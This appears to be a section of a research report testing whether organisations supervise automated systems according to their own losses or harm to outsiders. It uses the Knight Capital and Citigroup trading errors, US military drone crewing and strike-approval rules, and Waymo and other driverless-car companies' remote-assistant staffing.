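Neglect is even harder to rule out at Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and almost destroyed itself in 45 minutes. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The software split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders, and a counter stopped it from sending more once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest the old code.

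In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code. On August 1, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, which began sending child orders without a working check for when to stop. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had to buy back another $3.15 billion it had sold.

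Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. Five days later it agreed to raise $400 million from outside investors. Without that money, it said, the crisis would have threatened its ability to keep operating (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders and others got better ones, so their net loss was smaller than the price movements might suggest.

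Several people at Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old software. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw on Knight's main risk monitor that a large position was building up. But the monitor relied entirely on people to watch it, didn't show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they made the problem worse by removing the new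 software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented all of this. If the check had taken an hour and cost $200, even a one in 2 million chance of preventing the $460 million loss would have justified it for Knight, without counting any harm to other investors. Both hypotheses predict close supervision of a system that could ruin its owner and disrupt the market, so both were wrong in this case.

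A defender of the own-stake hypothesis could reply that firms respond to the losses they expect, and that Knight didn't know how much it could lose. The router's job was to pass on orders, so managers may not have realised it could put the firm's own money at risk. A footnote to the SEC's order gives some support for this. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight apparently had automatic protection where it recognised a trading risk, but none in the router, where the danger came from a software fault.

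This reply saves the hypothesis, but no case could count against it if we can explain every missing control by saying that the firm underestimated its losses. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its supervision seems to have responded more to the last accident than to others it could have foreseen.

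### Citigroup's known weaknesses

Citigroup's error in May 2022 is harder to blame on ignorance. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, and the system substituted a price of −1 for the missing data. The field that the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the expected figure, and the trader carried on.

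The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final confirmation showed that the basket was still worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Anthropic's testers behaved similarly, approving most of the dangerous commands they saw, but the trader was handling an employer's money in a real market.

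Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped most of the basket, and the algorithm was spreading the rest over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the trades "coincided with" the fall.

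The staff responsible for watching for such errors missed it. Those who normally monitored these orders were on leave that morning, and their desk had been short-staffed for a year because Citigroup could not fill a vacancy. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the market fall, phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out what had caused it. Another team's software filtered out nearly all of that team's alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

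Citigroup lost $48 million. Other investors' losses are much harder to estimate. A 4% fall takes $40 billion off every $1 trillion of shares, but prices recovered quickly and most shareholders didn't trade in those few minutes. Those who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought. The harm to outsiders was therefore far smaller than the temporary fall in market value, though it could still have been larger than Citigroup's loss.

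The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, lists years of earlier warnings about Citigroup's controls in its own *Final Notice* (2024). Internal auditors rated 79% of the controls they tested on this trading business as effective in 2018 and 61% in 2020. In August 2020 they reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in London, and warned that erroneous orders might exceed the bank's risk appetite and disrupt the market. The PRA also criticised the bank's controls repeatedly. Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, but some important gaps remained.

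The notice also sometimes shows whose losses the bank had in mind. Traders in another part of the business had changed a limit on automated price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of these changes raised the limit. An internal document listed the possible consequences as "operational losses and reputational damage", both of which would fall on the bank. The auditors' warning about market disruption shows that some staff did think about outsiders, so two documents are not enough to tell which concern was stronger.

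The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Poor coordination between offices seems a better explanation for London's nine-year delay than cost or motive. The bank added the block in London 11 days after the error, so cost can hardly have been the obstacle, and it had no obvious reason to care more about its own money, or about other investors, in New York.

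Citigroup set its new London limit at $4 billion, the same as in New York and almost three times the value of the shares it had sold by mistake. On its own, a block at that level would still have let through an error large enough to move the market. But the bank also tightened its limits on individual orders, and a $4 billion basket spread over a full day might disturb prices less than $1.4 billion sold in 14 minutes.

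### What the penalties added

The table compares each firm's market losses with the penalties it later paid. Merrill's penalty total includes the exchanges' $3 million fine, and Citigroup's combines the fines from the FCA and the PRA.

| Case | Firm's own trading loss | Penalties | Effect on share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Over $460 million | $12 million | 75 stocks moved more than 5% while Knight made over a fifth of the trades |
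| Merrill Lynch, 2012–2014 | No published total found; probably small | $15.5 million | At least 15 disruptions |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million | £61.6 million | Index fell just over 4% |

The SEC (2013) announced Knight's penalty as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. When the SEC fined Merrill three years later, it listed six cases under the rule, with penalties totaling about $43 million, less than a tenth of Knight's trading loss. A broker that feared a failure like Knight's would hardly have needed the fine as another reason to be careful. The penalties probably mattered more to Merrill and Citigroup, whose trading losses were smaller.

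A regulator can base a fine on a firm's revenue instead of measuring the harm to outsiders, so the fine doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to that harm. In the Citigroup case, the FCA started with the £480.8 million in revenue that the relevant desks had earned since 2013, which it treated as an indication of the harm they could do. It took 15% of that figure, cut the result by 45% after weighing aggravating and mitigating factors, and gave a further 30% discount for settling. It also counted the bank's own $48 million loss among the factors that made the breach less serious.

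### Protection that doesn't depend on the firm

Exchanges can protect investors even when a trading firm hasn't noticed its mistake or doesn't care about it. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock on every US exchange when its price moves too far too quickly. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) explains that a pause gives investors time to trade at rational prices. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note on Knight, quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as saying that circuit breakers had helped to limit the incident's impact.

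An exchange may also notice an error before the firm does. In May 2021 an exchange spotted Citigroup sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The bank's check for duplicate orders should have stopped them, but a software bug had disabled it months earlier, so it produced no alerts either. By the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the original order, the system had generated more than a million child orders.

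But a firm's staff can work around an exchange's limits. In 2018 an exchange's limit worked as designed and blocked a Citigroup order worth more than €20 million. The order was the purchase half of a transaction in which the bank would buy and sell the same number of shares. Staff split it into two smaller orders, and only the first, for 2 million shares at any price, reached the closing auction in time. They didn't see until the auction was over that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

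Circuit breakers also act only after the price has moved, so they can't help investors who have already traded. The exchanges' other remedy is to cancel trades far from the normal price. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists the thresholds that followed the flash crash: 10% for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. The cut-off in the Anadarko case, $87.56, was about 3% below the price before Merrill's orders.

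Cancelling trades protects an investor who sold at an absurdly low price. It can also rescue the firm that made the mistake, at the expense of anyone who bought from it in good faith. After Knight's failure, the SEC refused to cancel more trades than the rules allowed. Schapiro said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" and that Knight had to bear them itself. Cancelling more trades would have protected some outsiders but given brokers less reason to avoid errors. Circuit breakers probably weaken that incentive less, because they stop further trades without reversing earlier ones.

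### Firms without a public failure

Enforcement files don't include firms whose limits stopped a bad order or firms with loose limits and good luck, so they can't show how common loose limits are or whether firms with more to lose generally supervise more closely. The files were also written with hindsight, which can make one missing check look more obvious than it did among hundreds of others. Knight and Merrill both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

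The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is more encouraging. The regulator examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money, using their self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these checks on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. Firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely, a kind of caution that Knight lacked. The sample is small and the firms knew the regulator was reviewing them, but the FCA doesn't say it chose them because of a failure.

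The weaknesses were mostly in how firms oversaw the algorithms' conduct. At some firms, compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who ran them. Some firms tested whether an algorithm worked but mostly waited until after it had traded to examine its conduct, such as whether it might manipulate the market. Some had invested too little in surveillance for market abuse, and in some cases a few people had to handle a large number of alerts.

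This pattern modestly supports the own-stake hypothesis. The firms were better at preventing errors that would also hurt them. A limit on order size protects the firm's money as well as the market, while market abuse can make money for the firm and harm other investors. However, regulators require controls on both order size and market abuse, and it is much easier to check an order's size than to decide whether a series of orders is manipulative. That difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern even if the firms cared equally about both kinds of harm.

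The same rules are likely to apply to many AI agents that trade. The FCA's notice on Citigroup defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that placed orders on its own would probably meet that definition. The firm would then need to set trading limits, monitor the agent in real time and be able to cancel all its open orders at once.

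Hard blocks should work as well on an AI agent as on older software, because they check the order regardless of how the system arrived at it. They would be much less useful against an agent that misled other traders with orders of normal size. Preventing that would depend on testing and surveillance, where the FCA found more weaknesses. Firms that bought algorithms from outside vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had little technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. A firm that buys an AI agent could easily be in the same position.

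## Procurement, crewing and strike rules for military drones

Armed forces fly some drones that cost tens of millions of dollars and others that they expect to lose on the first mission. A common claim is that crews watch the expensive ones closely and give the cheap ones little attention, which is what the own-stake hypothesis predicts. Drones are a useful test because civilians harmed by a strike abroad can rarely sue the armed force responsible. In the accident model, λ is close to zero, so a force that cared only about its own losses would have little financial reason to protect those civilians.

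Supervising an armed drone involves both watching the aircraft so that it doesn't crash or stray and deciding what it may attack. An air force could do one of these jobs carefully and the other carelessly, so each hypothesis might hold for only one of them.

### Prices and crews

The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper is the usual example of a costly, closely watched drone. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* cites price estimates from $13 million, in accident reports, to $28 million, in a Congressional Research Service report. The manufacturer, General Atomics, confirmed a price of about $16 million. The often-quoted price of about $30 million is for a newer version, the MQ-9B.

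CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 think-tank brief that General Atomics helped to fund, describes how Reapers are crewed. The Air Force organises them into "combat lines" of four aircraft to keep at least one over the target area day and night. Each line needs 49 people at a home base and 59 near the area of operations. More than half of the 108 are maintainers. Ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who run the cameras and other sensors, work in shifts at the home base. Another three pilots and three sensor operators handle take-offs and landings from near the area of operations, because the satellite link is too slow for landing by hand from another continent.

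At any moment, one pilot and one sensor operator control each Reaper. That pair is the best measure of how closely people watch the aircraft, since most of the other 106 staff are off shift or doing repairs.

The price of the aircraft explains only part of this arrangement. The Air Force copied its staffing from squadrons of crewed aircraft and allowed only officers to fly the Reaper. The Army let enlisted soldiers fly its own version of the Reaper's predecessor, the MQ-1, with point-and-click controls and automatic landing. CSIS also found that the Air Force spent about as much on personnel for each Reaper as for each F-22, a fighter that cost many times more. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that costs several times as much as a Reaper, gives better support for the own-stake hypothesis. It reportedly needs 15 crews per line at the home base, compared with 10 for the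 Reaper. But the extra crews could reflect longer flights, and they don't mean more people watch the aircraft at once.

Two other aircraft fit the hypothesis poorly. Klare's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (2025) describes the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed fighter that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted jets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) counts the people involved in operating a first-person-view drone in Ukraine, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera.

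| Aircraft | Price each | People watching it |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | $13–28 million | One pilot and one sensor operator at all times |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $25–30 million (2024 estimate) | Planned: a pilot who is also flying another aircraft |
| First-person-view strike drone | Cheap enough to lose on each mission | Three to six people per strike, including an engineer who prepares the payload |

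The cheapest of the three drones has the largest crew. Besides the engineer, it needs a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack. These four people would spend two hours between them on a half-hour attack, while a 16-hour Reaper flight takes 32 hours of crew attention. Crews watch both aircraft throughout, but the Reaper gets more attention per flight and the cheap drone gets more per minute.

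The uncrewed fighter comes closest to a controlled comparison. It would cost at least as much as most estimates for a Reaper, but the Air Force plans to give it AI flight controls and let it attack enemy aircraft and air defences on its own once a nearby pilot authorises it. The Air Force thus plans to watch it less closely than a Reaper, which suggests that price alone does not decide how closely people watch an aircraft. However, the fighter is still in development, and an aircraft that can fly itself well needs less watching at any price.

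An expensive drone can also be a small loss compared with having a pilot shot down. The US has lost at least 35 Reapers in recent years, 23 of them to enemy fire over Iran and Yemen. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who oversaw Reaper crews, told Task & Purpose that the losses were "a big deal" for the fleet, but he preferred them to sending 100 aircraft to rescue one downed pilot. General Atomics sells pods that protect Reapers from missiles, but Cantwell said nobody had thought them worth buying. The military calls equipment "attritable" when commanders accept its loss in advance. The term usually describes cheap aircraft, but commanders have sometimes treated the Reaper as attritable too.

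### Rules based on the value of the aircraft

Price has a clearer influence on paperwork. In *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July 10 Department of Defense memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to account for small drones as "consumable commodities, not durable property". The order covers Groups 1 and 2 of the Pentagon's size classes, which are drones under 55 pounds (Defense One, 2025). Hegseth wrote that these drones resemble munitions more than expensive aircraft.

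Breaking Defense reported in October 2024 that the old classification made some soldiers hesitate to switch on a small drone, because a gust of wind or a dead battery could lead to an investigation into lost property. A force that cared only about its own money would not spend $2,000 of staff time investigating the loss of a $1,000 drone. But the Army had kept the rule for years, so bureaucratic habit can keep supervision above the level that the force's own losses would justify.

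The memorandum also lets colonels and officers of equivalent rank buy small drones, test them, train with them and grant "authority to operate" them, which clears the equipment for use but does not authorize attacks. These officers may not delegate that authority further, and they may test autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled. The memorandum does not change who may approve a strike.

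Some of its other provisions affect people nearby as well as the Pentagon's budget. Hegseth exempted most small drones from airworthiness requirements and from the joint minimum training standards, leaving each service to set its own training. Both exemptions could reflect the drones' low price or their low danger, since a light drone does less damage when it falls, which is why civil drone rules also consider weight. But once a drone carries explosives, its weight and price don't show how much harm it could do. Hegseth kept the boards that review requests to arm small drones, but they must now answer within 30 days, and he called risk-avoidance "our major risk".

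Accident categories depend on both the value of the aircraft and harm to people. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, a US military accident is Class A, the most serious category, if it causes at least $2.5 million of damage, destroys an aircraft, or kills or permanently disables someone. Class B starts at $600,000 of damage and Class C at $60,000, and both have injury criteria. The loss of a drone in Groups 1 to 3 doesn't count as a destroyed aircraft.

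A Reaper crash in an empty desert is a Class A accident because of the aircraft's price. A small drone crash in the same spot might not reach Class C. If either crash killed someone, it would be Class A. Price thus affects how thoroughly the armed forces investigate when nobody is badly hurt, but a death brings a full investigation whatever the drone's price.

These investigations can find causes that could recur on later flights. Air Force investigators examined the loss of 12 Reapers in accidents since 2021 and attributed some to pilots' mistakes and others to mechanical failures, such as a propeller that came off over the Mediterranean. If small drones crash for similar reasons, investigators are less likely to find out, even when the same fault could later injure a bystander.

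### Estimating civilian deaths before a strike

The price of the aircraft is not a factor in collateral damage estimation, the main US procedure for limiting civilian deaths from planned strikes. Analysts look at who and what is near the target and how far the weapon's blast and fragments could reach. They then consider whether a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another time of day would reduce the danger. If the number of civilians they still expect to die exceeds the limit for the operation, the strike request goes to a more senior commander.

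During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The same missile aimed at the same house would raise the same concern about civilian deaths whether it came from an expensive drone or a cheap one.

This is good evidence for the outsider-harm hypothesis, at least as a description of the rules. The people at risk are outsiders with almost no prospect of compensation through the courts, yet the level of approval required still rises with the number who might die. The law of war partly explains this, since it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But it doesn't specify which officer must approve a strike, so the armed forces chose that themselves.

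Senior approval does not guarantee restraint. Commanders sent Rumsfeld more than 50 strikes above the limit in 2003, and he approved all of them. Commanders may have proposed only strikes with a strong case, or the extra step may have changed very little. The procedure also depends on identifying the target correctly. If analysts mistake a family for a group of fighters, the estimate of civilian deaths can be zero, and a junior commander may be able to approve the strike.

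Armed forces also have selfish reasons to avoid killing civilians, because an incident can turn allies and local people against them. In a letter about autonomous weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the US could lose access to foreign bases and airspace because of incidents, and that adversaries might provoke them. Losing a base could matter far more to the Pentagon than losing a drone. Concern for its own position might therefore also lead a force to limit civilian deaths, if it understood how much strikes could damage that position.

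### The review of autonomous weapons

Collateral damage estimation applies to particular strikes, whereas the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies to types of weapon before anyone uses them. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2023 version of the directive, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets on its own once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

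Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it can't stay within its time and area limits, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

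The directive has no price threshold. A $500 drone that chose its own human targets would need senior review, while an unarmed reconnaissance drone worth $100 million is outside the directive's scope. The exemptions mostly depend on what the weapon attacks and whether someone can stop it. For instance, a system that shoots down incoming missiles to protect a base needs no senior review if an operator supervises it, but one that attacked people would need the review even with the same operator. The directive protects the force's own soldiers as well as bystanders, since its term "unintended engagement" covers attacks on both.

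The review may have little effect in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the Pentagon had used the directive's waiver for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on particular weapons. Congress has since passed a law that requires the defense secretary to report and explain each waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The reports may help those committees, but they won't necessarily show the public how often the rule makes a difference.

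The definitions leave some room for avoiding review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the armed forces intend to use it only against targets that an operator has selected, so two weapons with similar technology can be classified differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* questions whether the categories are precise enough for new weapons that use AI. *Defining Autonomy* objects that people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile, although software that assigns targets to many drones may soon make the important decision. It argues that this software should also count as an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, a force could send drones to targets that no person had considered and still describe each drone as following instructions.

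### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The order calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires that people be able to monitor what AI systems do and take corrective action.

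A draft defense bill would make the review harder to weaken by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the draft in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require a means of stopping each system and a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to confirm that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

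*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), creates a single manager responsible for both the safety and the rapid delivery of most drones outside the largest programs. The manager buys the drones, sets their safety certification standards, decides when they are ready for mass production and can halt their fielding. The policy office still leads on policy but must coordinate all drone policy with the manager. Hegseth told the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager could stop a dangerous drone quickly but will also answer for any delay, and the memorandum creates no comparable advocate for civilians.

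A new Autonomous Warfare Command may add to the pressure to buy quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying more value than it loses. That goal concerns what the military itself stands to gain or lose, but we can't infer from it how the command will approve strikes.

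In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm. The 2023 instruction on civilian harm seems to have remained in force, since the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), issued in June, still lists it among its references. But an instruction can remain in force after the people who carried it out have left, so this is weak evidence of how carefully commanders now review strikes.

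### Jamming, staff shortages and different missions

Jamming, rather than low price, may explain plans to reduce the crews of cheap drones. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and they crash or drift off course if an enemy jams it. *Defining Autonomy* presents this as a central reason to let drones navigate and find targets by themselves. Some of these functions are already routine in Ukraine, though no army has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission without a link. If jamming is the main reason for autonomy, armies should be adding autonomy first where jamming is worst, whatever the drone's price.

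A shortage of operators may also affect how closely people supervise drones. According to CSIS, 20% of the Air Force's drone pilot positions and 28% of its sensor operator positions were empty in September 2019. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At current crew sizes, an army would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to fly 1,000 drones at once.

In the accident model, a shortage raises c, the cost of a minute of supervision. If two tasks are equally quick to check, both lose the same number of minutes, but the task with less at stake reaches zero first. A shortage could therefore leave cheap drones unwatched even if commanders cared as much as before about their own losses and about civilians. The Air Force kept two people on each Reaper despite its empty positions, which suggests it was reluctant to reduce that crew, whether because of the aircraft's value, the danger to civilians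 or habit.

Cheap and expensive drones also do different work. A Reaper can watch a building for hours before anyone decides whether to strike, so its sensor operator would be useful even if nobody cared about losing the aircraft. A first-person-view drone usually flies a short one-way mission, in which steering the aircraft and carrying out the attack are almost the same action. Price also tends to rise with range and payload. The Reaper is expensive and can kill many people, so both hypotheses predict close supervision. An unarmed Global Hawk and a cheap armed drone would make a better comparison, but the armed forces publish much less about how closely people supervise the cheap one.

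### One operator for many drones

The best argument for supervising cheap drones less closely separates directing their movements from authorising their attacks. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake, argues that when each drone needs at least one operator, as is usual, human attention limits how many drones an army can use. Drake proposes that one operator direct several drones, telling them to search an area or investigate a contact, while software handles their routes and keeps them apart. The operator would still authorise each attack.

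As written, this plan fits both hypotheses. The army would supervise flying less closely, since a mistake there would usually make it lose a cheap aircraft, but would still require a person to approve attacks, where a mistake could kill a civilian. However, each operator would have to make more decisions about attacks. If an operator directed ten drones and each found a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would have at most one minute per target on average.

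An army could protect civilians by giving each operator fewer drones to supervise over a town than over an empty trench line. The outsider-harm hypothesis predicts that armies would do this even if the drones were identical and equally cheap. The own-stake hypothesis predicts the same number in both places, unless the army would itself lose something, such as a base, if civilians died. The number of drones per operator in each location would be a much better test than the price of the aircraft, but armies rarely publish it, and they keep most of their rules for approving strikes secret.

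## Staffing records of driverless-car companies

Driverless-car companies are almost as secretive as armies about their supervision ratios, but Waymo, which runs the largest fleet in the US, has released enough data for a rough estimate. Driverless cars help separate the deployer's losses from the harm to outsiders because they can harm outsiders in two ways that cost the company very different amounts. Hitting someone can lead to a lawsuit, a recall or the loss of a permit, while stopping in the road and holding up an ambulance may lead to nothing worse than a complaint.

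### What a remote assistant does

A driverless car can request guidance from a remote assistant, who may be in another state or country, when its software can't confidently handle a situation. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, a driverless-lorry company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. In its own letter, Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point, stops, and proposes a plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The car's software follows the suggestion only if it assesses the manoeuvre as safe.

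Most companies don't let remote assistants steer, brake or accelerate. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take over a car that has stopped or almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

This is weaker supervision than an approval rule because the car's software determines when to request human help. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it may never send a request.

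### Forty-three cars for each assistant

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio is lower for vehicles on the road, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. But the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and its members may be too busy to answer ordinary questions, which could make the ratio for those questions higher.

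Waymo's remote assistants take requests from a shared queue and usually answer within seconds, rather than each watching 43 cars. Waymo says the car resolves most of its questions itself before an answer arrives. The arrangement is closer to a call centre than to the two-person crew that continuously controls a Reaper drone.

Staff time per ride is therefore a better measure than cars per person. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides and driving more than 4 million miles a week, so assistants' time came to at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for questions.

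### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Waymo published these numbers the day it answered an inquiry from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Markey (2026) had written to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3. He asked how often assistants intervene, where they work, whether they hold driving licences, how the companies keep them sober, and how long messages take to travel between car and assistant. He also asked for internal policies, including the ratio of assistants to vehicles.

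*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven driverless-car companies all refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. None of the companies' letters gives a supervision ratio, and only Waymo's gives the number of people on duty. Waymo argued that competitors could use the details to follow its engineering progress. May Mobility objected that companies count interventions differently, so the figures could mislead.

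Because of these refusals, we can't tell whether Aurora has more assistants per vehicle than May Mobility. The comparison would have been useful because a loaded Aurora lorry on a motorway can do far more damage than a small May Mobility shuttle in a town centre.

The letters and follow-up correspondence do give some information about working arrangements:

| Company | One-way delay | Where assistants work | Remote driving |
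|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
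| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States | No |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these assistants don't drive the cars. If an assistant needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer a question, the extra tenth of a second added by working from the Philippines makes little difference. The delay matters more at Tesla, which allows remote driving and didn't disclose how long its delay is.

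About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them on American road rules and reserves the most complex work, including collisions, for staff in the US. The other companies in the inquiry use no overseas assistants and require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few employees whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's office considers Waymo's policy a serious risk, but it has no figures on whether the overseas staff make more mistakes.

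### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened on the morning of January 12, 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a question to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

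Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether the connection was slow. The assistant was in the US, which makes a missing licence unlikely and a slow connection less likely, since Waymo's domestic connections are faster than its overseas ones. The case undermines the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice, because Waymo's car had behaved correctly until the assistant gave it false information.

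More supervision would have helped here only if it had been more careful. Waymo grades its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage haste, but it also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. The NTSB has not said how long this assistant looked at the scene. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the error was not unique to remote assistance.

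Waymo had reason to take school buses seriously even without an injury. Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, federal regulators had opened an investigation in October, and Waymo had announced a recall in December to update the software in 3,067 cars.

### How the companies choose staffing levels

In its letter, Waymo says it forecasts requests for help by city, time of day and expected mileage, and schedules assistants to match. Requests per mile have fallen, and the company expects staffing to follow that trend. Motional describes similar progress. Its cars became so much better at avoiding unusual stationary obstacles that the share of requests concerning them fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026.

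Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are. If they have too much work, it brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or offers fewer cars to riders. Offering fewer cars costs Zoox revenue, so it is better evidence of commitment to adequate supervision than a promise to hire enough people. We don't know how often Zoox does this.

The companies defend low staffing mainly by arguing that remote assistants are not there to prevent crashes. The car must brake for a cyclist by itself, because no remote worker could react in time. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe even if no assistant answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. If these systems work as described, doubling the number of assistants would do little to prevent crashes and would leave more of them waiting for questions.

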